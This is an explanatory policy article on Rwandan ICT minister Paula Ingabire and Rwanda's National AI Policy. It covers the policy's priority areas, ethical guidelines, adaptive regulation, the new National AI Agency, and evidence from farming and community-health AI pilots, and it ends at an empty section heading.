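# Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's National AI Policy and African AI Governance

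## Who is Paula Ingabire, and what does Rwanda's National AI Policy say?

Paula Ingabire is a Rwandan politician who trained as a computer engineer. She became Minister of ICT and Innovation on 18 October 2018 and still held the post in October 2026. Her ministry (MINICT) wrote Rwanda's National AI Policy with the national utilities regulator, and the Cabinet approved it in April 2023. The policy is a five-year plan to train people, build computing and data infrastructure, and bring AI into public services and business, with ethical guidelines as its safeguard.

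Ingabire has a bachelor's degree in computer engineering and information technology from the University of Rwanda and graduated from the System Design and Management programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to the World Economic Forum's *Paula Ingabire*. Before she joined the Cabinet, she headed information technology at the Rwanda Development Board, a government agency, where she led national programmes on e-government and cybersecurity. *Hon. Paula Ingabire*, a conference biography from MWC Kigali, lists her as head of the board's ICT Business Development Department. She also coordinated Kigali Innovation City, the government's flagship project for a pan-African technology hub, and the creation of Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments for digital development.

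Ingabire is a trustee of the World Economic Forum and sits on the advisory board of its global network of Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The network's Kigali centre, C4IR Rwanda, helped produce the AI policy, so she has a role on both sides of the partnership between the government and the network.

### How the policy was made

MINICT shared the work with the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority (RURA), which licenses ICT operators, monitors them and enforces the terms of their licences, according to its *Latest Publications* page. RURA also regulates transport and water. C4IR Rwanda is a policy centre with no such powers. The World Economic Forum and MINICT launched it in 2020 as the first African centre in the network, according to the Forum's *Rwanda's AI strategy*. Ingabire said in The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency* that the centre exists to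 develop policy, coordinate interested parties and experiment with regulation of new technologies.

The ministry formally requested an AI policy in early 2020, according to the timeline in GIZ's *AI Playbook* (2025). FAIR Forward, the AI programme of the German development agency GIZ, supported the drafting, and through it MINICT and RURA engaged The Future Society, a non-profit think tank. The Internet Governance Forum's *AI Commons for Humanity* (2020) shows that the partners planned ethical guidelines and an implementation strategy from the start. The published policy credits MINICT and RURA as its developers and GIZ, The Future Society and C4IR Rwanda as supporters, although GIZ counts C4IR Rwanda as a joint leader.

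The drafters held eight workshops with over 120 participants, ran eight surveys and interviewed more than 35 people working on AI in Rwanda. The workshops were less broad than the total suggests, because only two were open to a mix of participants from six sectors and the other six were validation sessions with the public sector. GIZ, a sponsor of the process with no obvious reason to understate the breadth of consultation, names ministries, companies and academics as the key participants and does not mention civil society groups.

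Rwanda's National AI Policy became a government commitment in 2023, but its content is a year or two older. A draft existed by July 2021. The copy catalogued as the Ministry of ICT and Innovation's *The National AI Policy of Rwanda* (2022) is dated April 2022, while GIZ dates the final version to October 2022, after a summer of validation workshops. The Cabinet approved the policy on 20 April 2023, according to Access Partnership's consultancy note *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy*. In her launch remarks that June, Ingabire promised AI weather warnings for farmers and better bus scheduling in Kigali, allAfrica reported.

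### What the six priority areas contain

The public version of *The National AI Policy*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, is a summary of a longer document. It groups six priority areas into enablers, accelerators and one safeguard, and includes 14 recommendations and an implementation plan for the fiscal years 2023/24 to 2027/28. The plan's activities are numbered up to 73, and GIZ repeats that total, but there are 75 because the numbers 49 and 50 are each used twice.

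| Priority area | Group | Recommendations | Activities | Main lead institutions | An indicator of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and AI literacy | Enabler | 4 | 21 | Ministry of Education, Responsible AI Office | Professionals trained in data and AI |
| Infrastructure and computing | Enabler | 2 | 18 | Rwanda Information Society Authority, Rwanda Development Board | Change in the cost of cloud services |
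| Data | Enabler | 1 | 7 | MINICT, C4IR Rwanda | Volume of open, AI-ready data |
| AI in the public sector | Accelerator | 3 | 10 | MINICT, C4IR Rwanda | AI solutions adopted in government |
| AI in the private sector | Accelerator | 2 | 12 | MINICT, C4IR Rwanda | AI solutions deployed in the Rwandan market |
| Ethical guidelines | Safeguard | 2 | 7 | RURA, MINICT | Companies and public bodies using the guidelines |

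On skills, the policy recommends retraining the workforce, building up university teaching and research, adapting the school curriculum, and making it easier for students and professionals to move in and out of the country. The plan turns these recommendations into tax relief for employers who retrain staff, technology labs in schools, funded places on master's and doctoral programmes, and a special visa for exceptional talent. One indicator, labelled "skills export", is the number of Rwanda-trained AI professionals who go to work elsewhere, which another government might consider brain drain.

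For infrastructure, the policy's first aim is to give local companies and researchers affordable access to cloud computing, meaning rented storage and processing power. Its second, more ambitious aim is for Rwanda to host a cloud serving the region and the continent. The indicator for that second aim is only "a blueprint" for a very large data centre, so the government could meet it without building anything. According to the policy, most public and private data in Rwanda are inaccessible, and many have never been digitised. It recommends a task force to write common rules for sharing data and a programme to make public datasets usable.

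The public-sector recommendations cover training for regulators, an annual index of Rwanda's readiness for AI, and better public services through pilots, procurement rules and a fund to share the risk of new projects. For business, the ministry proposes five National AI Projects, each taken as far as a proof of concept, along with a fund to invest in AI start-ups and a Presidential Council on AI with members from universities and industry. As safeguards, the government is to apply RURA's ethical guidelines and take part in international bodies that shape AI principles.

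C4IR Rwanda leads or co-leads 19 of the plan's 75 activities. Its tasks include developing procurement guidelines for AI in government and building the annual readiness index. The index is one of the main tools for measuring progress under the policy, which the centre also helped to produce.

Nearly all the indicators are counts of people trained, citations, downloads, venture capital or memberships of international platforms. Another is Rwanda's rank in a global AI index. The published summary sets no baselines or targets for any of them, and it includes no count of harms, complaints or failed projects. Every indicator could rise without showing whether patients or farmers were better off.

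### The Responsible AI Office

The ministry recommended opening a Responsible AI Office inside MINICT in the policy's first year. The office would coordinate the institutions in the plan, promote responsible use of AI in government and business, and represent Rwanda in international forums. It would also monitor, evaluate and publicise the policy, which is an uncomfortable mix because staff would be judging a policy they publicise. By December 2025 there had been no evaluation, although the government expected to carry one out, according to the OECD.AI Policy Navigator's *The National AI Policy* (2025).

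The office leads the work on tax incentives for training and cloud computing, a calendar of AI meet-ups, and networking events with Rwandans abroad. It also shares the lead on a platform for matching companies with test projects. These activities have little to do with ethical responsibility, and RURA and MINICT are in charge of the ethics activities.

In June 2024, Victor Muvunyi, a senior technologist at MINICT, told the Kigali newspaper The New Times that the ministry had set up an AI office. In CIPIT's *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* (2026), researchers at Strathmore University in Nairobi found no office of quite the same form in Kenya, Tanzania or Uganda. The Rwandan office's work is now passing to the National AI Agency, which the Cabinet approved in June 2026, iAfrica reported.

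### RURA's ethical guidelines, and whether anything binds

The full title of RURA's text is "Guidelines on the Ethical Development and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence". Muvunyi summarised its principles for The New Times. Beneficence and non-maleficence mean that AI systems should serve human wellbeing and do no harm. Autonomy rules out systems that overly control or manipulate people. Justice covers bias, stigmatisation and discrimination, and explicability requires openness about how developers build a system. The first four are the standard principles of medical ethics.

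It is unclear when the public could first read the guidelines. The policy summary describes them as already published, but in September 2023 a UNESCO specialist, Ngandeu Ngatta Hugue, said in The New Times' *UNESCO's 10 ethics on Artificial Intelligence (AI) use* that they were "to be published soon". If Hugue was right, the Cabinet approved the policy some months before the guidelines, its one safeguard, were public.

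The published policy does not oblige companies to follow the guidelines. RURA and MINICT are to "promote and advertise" them, hold a yearly forum on how people use them and revise them every three years. The indicator is the number of companies that use them, which makes sense only if companies may decline. The policy also offers sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products, to developers who want them. RURA has power over the telecoms operators it licenses and might in principle add AI conditions to their licences, but the plan does not include this.

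Public bodies are under somewhat more pressure because each activity is scheduled and has a lead institution, and a Cabinet decision backs the plan. One activity would add AI ethics to the formal responsibilities of the digital departments in ministries and agencies, and the recommendations include a network of AI Ethics Officers across government. These measures are the closest the text comes to a duty, and they carry no penalty for an agency that does nothing.

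Binding rules come from elsewhere, chiefly the 2021 data protection law, which applies to AI systems when they process personal data. CIPIT found no dedicated AI statute as of mid-2026. In contrast to RURA's approach, the National Bank of Rwanda's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management for Financial Institutions* (2026) require banks and other financial firms to keep an inventory of their AI systems and to assess the impact of high-risk ones before using them.

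### Is 70 per cent of the policy about skills?

At the policy's launch, Ingabire said that "70 per cent of the policy is focused on skills" (Nkurunziza, 2026, *Rwanda's AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency*). She said this was intentional, because without the right skills the government could not support the industry.

The published text does not support the 70 per cent figure. Skills account for 4 of the 14 recommendations (29 per cent) and 21 of the 75 activities (28 per cent). A fairer count would add ten training activities listed under other areas, including cloud skills for graduates, a study of skills gaps in data centres, sessions on data sharing, courses for civil servants and procurement staff, and workshops for companies. That brings the total to 31 of 75, or 41 per cent. The share approaches 70 per cent only if everything on data centres, cloud services and data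 also counts as skills, which gives 52 of 75, or 69 per cent. That count includes a plan to allocate land for data centres, which is not training.

The claim could still be true if skills receive most of the policy's money despite making up a minority of its activities, since postgraduate scholarships and school laboratories cost much more than workshops. The New Times reported in May 2023 that the policy needed $76.5 million over five years, of which at least $1.2 million was already funded, but it gave no breakdown by area. According to GIZ, the detailed implementation plan contains budgets, but the public summary omits them, so no published figures support this explanation.

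Ingabire has not always given the same figure. In Paris she put talent at "maybe 60 per cent" of the policy and strategy, as quoted in The New Times' *Paris ICT minister on how Rwanda uses AI in healthcare, agriculture*. Her percentages are best read as a statement of priorities, and they hold up reasonably well as one, since skills have more recommendations and more activities than any other area. The need for skills is real too. UNDP's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) listed a shortage of advanced AI talent and low AI literacy among the obstacles the country still faced three years after the Cabinet approved the policy.

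### Risk, and what the policy leaves out

Early in the text, MINICT describes the opportunities of AI as "inextricably connected with risks which require ethical principles and precautions", and it later writes of "significant risks" in many applications. The summary does not describe a particular harm, rank risks by severity or identify uses that the government should forbid or restrict. That work falls to RURA's guidelines, which are meant to address risks across the life of an AI system. The summary mentions job disruption mainly as a reason for retraining.

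The policy does not address highly capable general-purpose models, which one developer trains and thousands of others put to different uses. The timing partly explains this, since the text is dated April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. However, the Cabinet approved the policy five months after that release, and the public summary still matches the April 2022 copy. The closest thing to a mechanism for catching up is a revision of the guidelines every three years, which is supposed to reflect the latest trends in AI, but three years is a long interval in this field.

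The policy also lacks provisions on liability and redress, including who pays when an AI system causes harm and where an injured person can complain. The principles that UNESCO presented to MINICT officials in Kigali in September 2023 address both issues. They include legal responsibility for AI-based decisions, audits and protection for whistle-blowers, and a warning that opaque systems can undermine the right to an effective remedy. Muvunyi responded that the AI policy would guide implementation in line with those recommendations, but the published text contains no provision that would do so for liability.

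The gap mattered in practice from the beginning. When the Cabinet approved the policy, nurses at the call centre of Babyl, a telehealth company with over 2.6 million registered patients in Rwanda, were already using an AI tool to help decide what care a caller needed, The New Times reported. The policy offered no guidance on whether the company, the nurse or the ministry should be held responsible if the tool directed a patient to the wrong care.

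## What does Ingabire say about the benefits, risks and regulation of AI?

Ingabire argues that governments should use AI where it solves a public problem. She sees exclusion from the technology and dependence on foreign suppliers as the main dangers for Africa. She prefers to write rules for each use of AI as Rwanda adopts it. She had already expressed most of these views at Davos in 2024 and 2025, but her emphasis has since moved from access to AI towards control over it.

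### Starting from a public problem

Ingabire gave her fullest account of AI's benefits on 20 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The moderator, Rudra Chaudhuri of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, asked how AI services that are useful would cover their costs. She called return on investment a good measure but said that "value cannot just be seen in monetary terms", according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). This transcript is machine-made and gets her name wrong, so it may contain other small errors. She said the government starts by asking what problem it wants to solve, and whether AI is the best solution or only part of one.

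Her examples were lesson planning and marking for teachers, diagnostic support for community health workers, and better information for farmers. At Davos a month earlier, she had described a malaria programme in which software predicts where mosquitoes breed and drones spray those places. Officials say malaria has fallen in the communities concerned, but *Rwanda Puts Technology at Core of Development, Minister Says* (Mwakalebela, 2026) gives no figures.

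Starting from the problem is sensible because it lets a ministry conclude that it does not need AI. But in New Delhi, Ingabire gave no example of a problem for which Rwanda had considered AI and chosen something else.

According to the World Economic Forum's *AI: Lifting All Boats*, Ingabire told a Davos panel on 22 January 2025 that a study of Rwanda had found that even basic uses of AI could contribute at least 6 per cent of GDP. She compared this with an estimate from Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that AI could add 0.8 per cent to global growth. The two figures are not comparable, because Georgieva was talking about the annual growth rate, while Ingabire gave a total contribution without specifying a period. Ingabire also did not name the study.

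In her New Delhi answer, Ingabire also did not say who would pay the running costs. In a speech in Kigali on 1 September 2026, published as Ingabire (2026), *Here Is Our AI Plan to Reach 2.5 Million Rwandan Farmers*, she asked partners for "patient, multi-year financing" to take working projects to millions of people. She also gave her clearest definition of success there, as whether farmers plant at the right time, catch diseases before losing a crop, get credit and receive a fair price. This standard is more demanding than that of the National AI Policy, whose indicators mostly count outputs such as people trained.

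### The digital divide

Ingabire said at Davos on 21 January 2025, "If we are not careful, AI will exacerbate the digital divide" (allAfrica, 2025, which misprints the date as 21 February). She wanted wider access to computing power and AI models, and more people able to use them. She also acknowledged that many students in Rwanda and elsewhere in Africa still had no device of their own.

The next day she gave figures for the gap at home. Mobile networks covered about 93 per cent of Rwanda's population, but many people did not use them, mainly because they lacked digital skills or affordable devices and internet access. About 81 per cent of households had electricity. A year earlier, at a Davos press conference on 18 January 2024, she had been more upbeat about infrastructure. She argued that Africa could adopt new technology easily because it had few old systems to replace, according to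 Digital Watch's *Press Conference* (2024), a machine-written summary. The two positions are compatible, but a country without old systems may also lack the power supply and connections that AI needs.

By September 2026, Ingabire was treating inclusion as a design requirement. She said AI services for farmers must work through voice calls, basic phones and extension agents (advisers who visit farms), and offline where possible. Officials can check a product against these requirements before buying it, which makes them more practical than a general call for access.

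Georgieva raised a difficulty for this approach in the 2025 panel. She said a person with a phone can get a diagnosis or a weather warning from AI, but a phone is not enough to make AI part of a country's economic growth. Cheap access could therefore leave Rwandans as customers of an industry based elsewhere, the problem Ingabire has stressed most since then.

### Dependence and AI sovereignty

Ingabire told the East African Community's science, technology and innovation conference that "the greatest risk is remaining consumers of AI systems built elsewhere." She said systems trained on foreign data may misdiagnose patients, misread markets and misclassify crops. Nkurunziza's *Africa Must Build Its Own AI, Says Rwanda's ICT Minister* reports the speech without giving its date. The three-day conference opened in Kigali on 30 March 2026, according to EAC Germany's *The East African Community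 Takes a Defining Step* (2026).

This is a change of emphasis from January 2025, when she spoke of opening up access to the AI models "that are out there", most of which are foreign. The change was gradual, as she was already arguing for homegrown solutions a few weeks later at the Paris AI Action Summit.

Her warning combines two separate claims. The first is that a system may be inaccurate in Rwanda because its developers had little data on Rwandan patients, crops or speech. Better local data would help with that, whoever owns the system. The second is that a foreign company controls the system it supplies, and can raise its prices, change the product or withdraw it. A foreign system trained on Rwandan data might diagnose patients very well and still leave the health service dependent on its supplier.

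The claim about control is part of a wider debate on AI sovereignty, a country's ability to control the data, computing power and AI systems it depends on. In November 2025, Uganda's science minister, Monica Musenero, warned that reliance on foreign systems could drain the country's economy, according to allAfrica's *Uganda: Musenero Urges Uganda to Build Local AI* (2025). In September 2026, Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, similarly contrasted countries that participate in the AI economy with those that are only a market for it, according to Whitehead's *A Market, Not a Participant* (2026).

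Two executives on the 2025 Davos panel argued against strict data sovereignty. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that Africa would fall behind if every country refused to use data centres outside its borders. His example was a planned $1 billion data centre in Kenya, which he said could serve Rwanda only if East African governments agreed to share it. Hatem Dowidar, chief executive of the telecoms group e&, wanted regulators to let countries store protected data abroad. Both companies would gain from such rules, but the point about cost is sound because few African countries can fill a large data centre alone.

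Ingabire's position is closer to theirs than her "greatest risk" speech suggests. On the same panel she backed rules for moving data across African borders and a shared East African energy supply for AI. In New Delhi she objected to deals in which a foreign company trains its system on Rwandan data and leaves behind only an application. She wants suppliers to train Rwandans and develop the product with them. She treats sovereignty as largely a matter of skills and the terms of such deals, and does not ask Rwanda to build everything itself.

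Skills may be the hardest part. In Paris, Ingabire said that local start-ups had raised a Kinyarwanda language model's accuracy from about 16 to 86 per cent in about eight months, The New Times reported. But the columnist Carl Mabuka wrote in allAfrica's *Rwanda: From Policy to People* (2026) that when he looked for someone in Kigali who could adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, he found two people, and neither had time left that year. One search is weak evidence about the whole labour market, but it suggests that few local people may be available even to adapt an existing model, which is much easier than building one.

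Money is a further constraint. At the Kigali conference, a speaker for the East African Community's Council of Ministers warned that the region would "always remain consumers" if it did not pay for its own plans. By that standard, Rwanda still depends on outside support. Euronews (2026) reported that in January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced $50 million in funding, technology and support for AI in African health care, starting in Rwanda. Ingabire's condition that partners build local skills could reduce this dependence over time, but only if the government is willing to turn down attractive offers that do not meet it.

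### Jobs, skills and values

On 21 October 2026, Ingabire spoke to young people at an event with President Paul Kagame that drew 10,000 people to Kigali's BK Arena. She said technology was changing work in every sector and that they should use the internet to learn skills instead of mainly for entertainment. They did not need to return to formal education, and digital tools could help farmers and tailors as well as programmers, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Use Social Media to Build Skills* (2026). She also linked higher productivity to businesses being able to expand and hire more people.

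Higher productivity does not guarantee more jobs, because a firm can also produce the same amount with fewer staff. Her advice also leaves much of the adjustment to individuals and works best for those who already have a device and an internet connection. The immediate disruption may be smaller in poor countries than in rich ones. Georgieva said in 2025 that AI would affect, for better or worse, 26 per cent of jobs in low-income countries and 60 per cent in advanced economies.

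In her September speech, Ingabire said AI was not about replacing farmers or agronomists. She later said technology would let Rwanda "reach more farmers with fewer extension officers". Although this sounds like replacement, she probably meant fewer officers per farmer, since she also promised to keep hiring officers. That would protect existing jobs but reduce the number of new ones Rwanda needs to create.

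Ingabire has asked developers to consider values as well as productivity. In Embedded's podcast *Inside Rwanda's AI Blueprint*, released on 15 April 2025, she discussed transparency, privacy and respect for cultural context, and said that women should lead the design of AI systems as well as use them, according to the podcast's summary. She also said that successful adoption depends on data, skills, computing infrastructure, regulation and practical uses, Kagina wrote in *Minister Ingabire urges innovators to build AI solutions with values, ethics*. Local start-ups matter to this argument because they are more likely to notice when a system misinterprets the people it serves.

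### How adaptive regulation works

In New Delhi, Ingabire described Rwanda's approach to regulation as "adaptive". The government first looks for the uses of AI that would benefit society most, and deploys them. It then identifies the risks particular to each use and writes rules for those risks. She contrasted this with "a very abstract regulatory framework", which might not address the problems that arise.

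If community health workers started using an AI diagnostic tool, officials might discover that it often misses a serious illness in infants, and then require health workers to refer every infant with certain symptoms. An AI tool for farmers would need different rules, perhaps on who checks its fertiliser advice. A general law passed in advance would probably contain neither rule.

She had outlined the same idea at the January 2024 press conference, saying that the government was using AI and using what it learned to shape its rules. At Davos in 2025 she said, "We can't only put on a hat of regulations and policymaking," and argued that officials should experiment with AI so that they understand how it works in practice before they legislate.

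In April 2025, Ingabire gave innovation and oversight equal weight. "For us, these two things coexist," she told the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, citing Rwanda's ethical guidelines, which address bias and discrimination (Tih, 2025, *Africa's Innovation Potential Takes Center Stage at Kigali AI Summit*). By February 2026, she was putting benefits first and regulation second. The difference is small and may partly reflect the subject of the New Delhi panel, which was how to speed up adoption.

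### Do the rules come in time?

Terah Lyons, head of AI and data policy at the bank JPMorgan Chase, supported Ingabire's approach on the New Delhi panel. She argued that judging risk by individual use keeps the discussion practical and lets rules fit their setting. Her bank has worked this way for over ten years. But banks already have experienced regulators and large risk departments, so what works for them may not work in a rural clinic or a school. The National Bank of Rwanda's 2026 guidelines are consistent with this, since an established regulator issued them for a single sector. Lyons also wanted a common global baseline, which would suit a bank operating in more than 100 countries.

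John Palfrey, a law professor who heads the MacArthur Foundation, a large American philanthropy, instead called for "a stable regulatory regime" that puts people first. He did not reject adaptive rules, but he disputed that governments must choose between regulation and innovation, since regulation sometimes prompts innovation. *AI, Data Protection and the Rule of Law*, from Rwanda's Ministry of Justice, quotes a stronger warning from an opening speech that without clear legal frameworks AI can threaten privacy, equity, accountability and fundamental rights.

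The most serious weakness of adaptive regulation is that, if officials learn about a risk by watching a system in use, no rule protects the first patients or farmers who encounter it. Babyl's call-centre tool, which was in use before any AI rule covered it, is an early example. Small, supervised trials would limit the harm, but Ingabire did not say in New Delhi that every use must begin with one.

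If a health tool, a school tutor and a farm adviser all run on the same language model, a flaw in its Kinyarwanda could affect all three. Each ministry might treat the errors as its own small problem, with nobody responsible for the model itself. The government also has a conflict of interest, because it promotes AI, deploys it and decides whether it has gone wrong.

Ingabire says Rwanda builds in safeguards "by design". She says the government did not want to wait for a crisis before asking who was using its data, and points to the data protection law as the foundation. She also expects that Rwandans who help develop a system will understand it well enough to inform its regulation.

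The answer is only partly convincing. The data protection law does protect people from the first day of a new service, but it is a general law that Rwanda passed in advance, so it supports broad rules more than adaptive ones. It also doesn't cover every harm, since a tool can handle personal data lawfully and still give a patient the wrong diagnosis. Without contradicting Ingabire's argument, Rwanda could keep adaptive rules for the details and add a few general duties, such as testing before use and a right to complain.

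### Frontier AI

In these speeches and interviews, Ingabire says little about loss of control, catastrophic misuse or frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems). She attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where Rwanda signed a joint declaration on AI risks. Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'* quoted her only on the national policy. When Chaudhuri asked her in New Delhi about a global compact on AI risk, she said one was possible if it reflected local contexts, but did not say which dangers it should cover.

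Her focus is understandable, because Rwanda mostly uses models that others develop and she has little influence over how they do so. But adaptive regulation is poorly suited to these risks. If a model can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, it can do so before any Rwandan ministry decides how to use it, and rules for clinics or farms would not remove that ability.

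## What has Rwanda built under the policy, and how are people's data protected?

By late 2026, Rwanda had an AI office in the ministry, a new National AI Agency with its first senior staff, and AI projects in farming, health and education. Most projects were still in tests or pilots, and there was little public evidence that they had improved people's health or harvests. A 2021 law protects the personal data that these services use, but the body that enforces it is part of the government.

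### From an AI office to a national agency

The ministry seems to have opened the Responsible AI Office roughly on time. The policy called for it in the first year of implementation, which ended in June 2024, and Muvunyi mentioned an "AI office" that month. This was probably the same body, because iAfrica's report of the handover to the new agency also places the AI Office inside the ministry.

The Responsible AI Office may never have had the authority the policy intended. It was supposed to coordinate the whole implementation plan, yet The New Times reported in 2024 that the Rwanda Information Society Authority, the government's IT agency, was responsible for implementing the policy. Two years later, Ingabire told The New Times that several institutions were doing important AI work, "yet none holding a single mandate to drive AI transformation at national scale." The office was meant to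 fill that role, so her remark implies that it had not done so.

The Cabinet approved the National AI Agency on 8 June 2026. Its resolution covers AI development, adoption, governance and investment, according to allAfrica's *Govt to Set Up National Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2026). Ingabire said that "readiness is not the same as delivery" and named five obstacles for the agency to tackle: slow implementation, limited access to AI-ready data, too little computing infrastructure, difficulty attracting talent and lack of investment. She argued that countries that move early will capture the new industries and well-paid jobs.

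C4IR Rwanda will keep its policy work, while the agency focuses on deploying AI, building infrastructure, developing talent and helping companies sell their products. Their work will overlap, and someone will have to decide which of C4IR Rwanda's activities under the policy should move to the agency. *Rwanda's AI Agency Is Timely, but Delivery Will Matter Most* (2026), a New Times editorial republished by allAfrica, warned against adding bureaucracy that duplicates existing work and called for measurable goals and adequate funding.

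Later in June, Mabuka complained in *From Policy to People* that the agency had no public budget, timeline or staffing plan. President Kagame filled three senior posts on 27 October, according to allAfrica's *National Ai Agency Gets New Leaders* (2026). Olivier Twagirayezu, who had directed the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub since 2025, became chief operations officer. Jessica Ingabire, a former analyst in the President's Office with a master's degree from MIT, became chief delivery officer, and Robert Kayinamura became chief strategy and partnerships officer. The article does not name a chief executive or anyone in charge of ethics and safety.

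### Should one body promote AI and oversee it?

The agency's mandate includes ethics and safety alongside industry growth and commercialisation. One practical reason to combine these roles is that Rwanda has few AI specialists, and a separate regulator would have to compete with the agency for them. People who work on a project every day may also notice its faults before an outside inspector would.

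If the government judges the agency by how many services it launches and how much investment it attracts, its managers will be reluctant to withdraw a flawed product. Local companies already expect the agency both to regulate AI and to support their businesses. In allAfrica's *Early-Stage Startups Highlight Gaps New Ai Agency Could Solve* (2026), Samuel Mizero, founder of the start-up UMVA AI, complained of working "without a central government umbrella regulating AI technology" and said he wanted the agency to press for cheaper electricity for companies like his.

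It would be better for the agency to test systems and advise on safety, and for a separate body to have the power to halt them. In *Advancing science through the development of artificial intelligence*, Hanyurwimfura (2026) says that Rwanda lacks clear enforcement mechanisms and the capacity to monitor compliance, and proposes an independent AI ethics council to oversee it. Existing regulators fill part of the gap. The National Bank supervises AI in finance, and the National Cyber Security Authority can act when a system misuses personal data. But neither has an obvious role if an AI farming assistant recommends the wrong pesticide.

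### The AI Scaling Hub

The Rwanda AI Scaling Hub is a donor-backed programme to take AI projects from pilot to national use. A New Times headline puts its funding at Rwf25 billion (roughly $17 million). That is between a fifth and a quarter of what the government said the whole policy would cost over five years. Hanyurwimfura writes that the government also announced a plan in March 2025 to develop 50 AI applications in health, education, agriculture and public administration.

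The hub and the agency have much the same purpose. Twagirayezu's move between them should help with continuity, but the government has yet to explain whether the hub will remain a separate programme. It also matters how the government counts the 50 applications, because a prototype is much easier to produce than a service people use every day.

### Farming and the Kinyarwanda figures

Tunga is an AI voice assistant that the agriculture ministry is testing through its call centre. Farmers ask questions in Kinyarwanda, and Tunga searches a knowledge base that the ministry, its agricultural research board and their partners have checked. In her September 2026 speech, Ingabire said that Tunga answered 60 per cent of questions correctly in testing and that it passes unclear ones to a human expert.

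She did not say what happened to the other 40 per cent. If Tunga passed nearly all of them to an expert, it would already save the call centre a lot of work at little risk to farmers, but if it answered many wrongly, farmers could lose their crops. The error rate among the questions Tunga answered would therefore be more useful than the 60 per cent figure.

The government wants to raise the coverage of its farm advisory service from 35 per cent in 2023 to 69 per cent in 2029, which Ingabire said would mean reaching more than 2.5 million farmers. This target covers human advisers as well as AI, so meeting it would not prove that Tunga works. The government has experience reaching farmers on basic phones. More than 1.5 million have registered on Smart Nkunganire, which lets them order subsidised seeds and fertiliser through a simple phone menu, but diagnosing a sick plant is far more complex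 than processing an order.

Ingabire also gave a figure of 86 per cent in Paris for the accuracy of the start-ups' Kinyarwanda language model. The New Times (2025) does not report what they measured, which may have been the share of words the model transcribed correctly, the quality of its translations or its answers to factual questions. The Gates Foundation's *Unleashing the Benefits of Large Language Models (LLMs) to Low-Resource Languages* describes a Rwandan project that combined a Kinyarwanda translation model with GPT-4 and included plans to assess the translations, but nothing connects that project to her figure. Without knowing the test, readers can infer little from the figure about how well the model would serve a farmer or a patient.

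### What the health studies found

Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, who treat common illnesses close to people's homes and have limited clinical training. Expertise France's *AI-CHW Rwanda* reports that they handled 55 per cent of the country's malaria cases in 2022, up from 13 per cent in 2015, and describes a planned AI platform to train and supervise them.

The best published evidence on AI advice for these workers is *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 101 community health workers in four districts to record typical cases and questions in Kinyarwanda, and kept 5,609 of these. Rwandan doctors and nurses answered the questions, as did five language models. Experts scored the answers to a sample of 506 questions on 11 measures, each out of 5.

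All five models outscored the clinicians. The best, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, averaged about 4.5, and Gemini-2 scored 0.83 points higher than the doctors. Meditron produced unusable text in Kinyarwanda, but the other four models scored only 0.15 points lower on average in Kinyarwanda than in English. An answer cost less than half a US cent from a model, $3.80 from a nurse and $5.43 from a doctor, although Rutunda and colleagues think consulting fees inflated the human costs.

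These results are encouraging, but they show only that the models write good answers, not that they improve care. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a follow-up study, makes clear that the health workers were simulating requests for help. The experts seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers to the clinicians' short ones. Linguists also corrected the transcripts of the recordings, but a health worker with a phone in a village would not have that help. Several of the researchers work for organisations that develop or promote such tools in Rwanda, including C4IR Rwanda and the Kigali company Digital Umuganda.

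*New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025), from the global health non-profit PATH, describes the next step, a "silent" trial with real consultations that began in July 2025. A phone app records the consultation, and a language model suggests a diagnosis, a treatment and whether to refer the patient. The health worker never sees the suggestions, so a bad one cannot harm anyone, and an expert panel judges them afterwards. PATH expected results in September 2025, but none appear to be public yet. The New Times reported that Ingabire told the Paris summit, five months before the trial began, that an AI tool for community health workers had already improved efficiency, but it gave no figures.

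Ordinary software has not reached most of these workers either. By December 2024, 1,500 of them, about 2.5 per cent of the total, had an app that guides them through fixed questions, according to the trial protocol, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*.

Trials elsewhere in Africa are a reason for caution. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned clinical officers at 16 Kenyan facilities to work with or without AI advice, and followed 9,691 patients. ReachMD reported that the AI improved record-keeping and treatment plans but made no measurable difference to the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days. A Nigerian study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found that academic doctors who reviewed care plans on paper preferred those written with AI help, while doctors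 who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. Rutunda and colleagues relied on reviewers who had not examined the patients, so their scores may overstate the benefit to patients.

In a larger pilot, the health ministry plans to try AI tools in more than 50 clinics through the Gates Foundation and OpenAI project announced in January 2026, according to iAfrica. Rwanda has one health worker for every 1,000 patients, a quarter of the recommended number, so even a tool that only saved time on paperwork could be valuable. Audace Niyonkuru, head of Digital Umuganda, warned in The Republic's *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* that tools that do not work in Kinyarwanda would be "a serious barrier to effective care". His company develops Kinyarwanda technology and would benefit if clinics took his advice, but he is right that most patients do not speak English.

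Rutunda and colleagues calculated that expert review of the advice nationwide would cost over $13 million a year if each community health worker asked one question per working day. That figure assumes reviewers would be paid a tenth of what the researchers paid their own. The researchers suggest automated checks, which would also need testing.

### Does the Anthropic agreement build local capacity?

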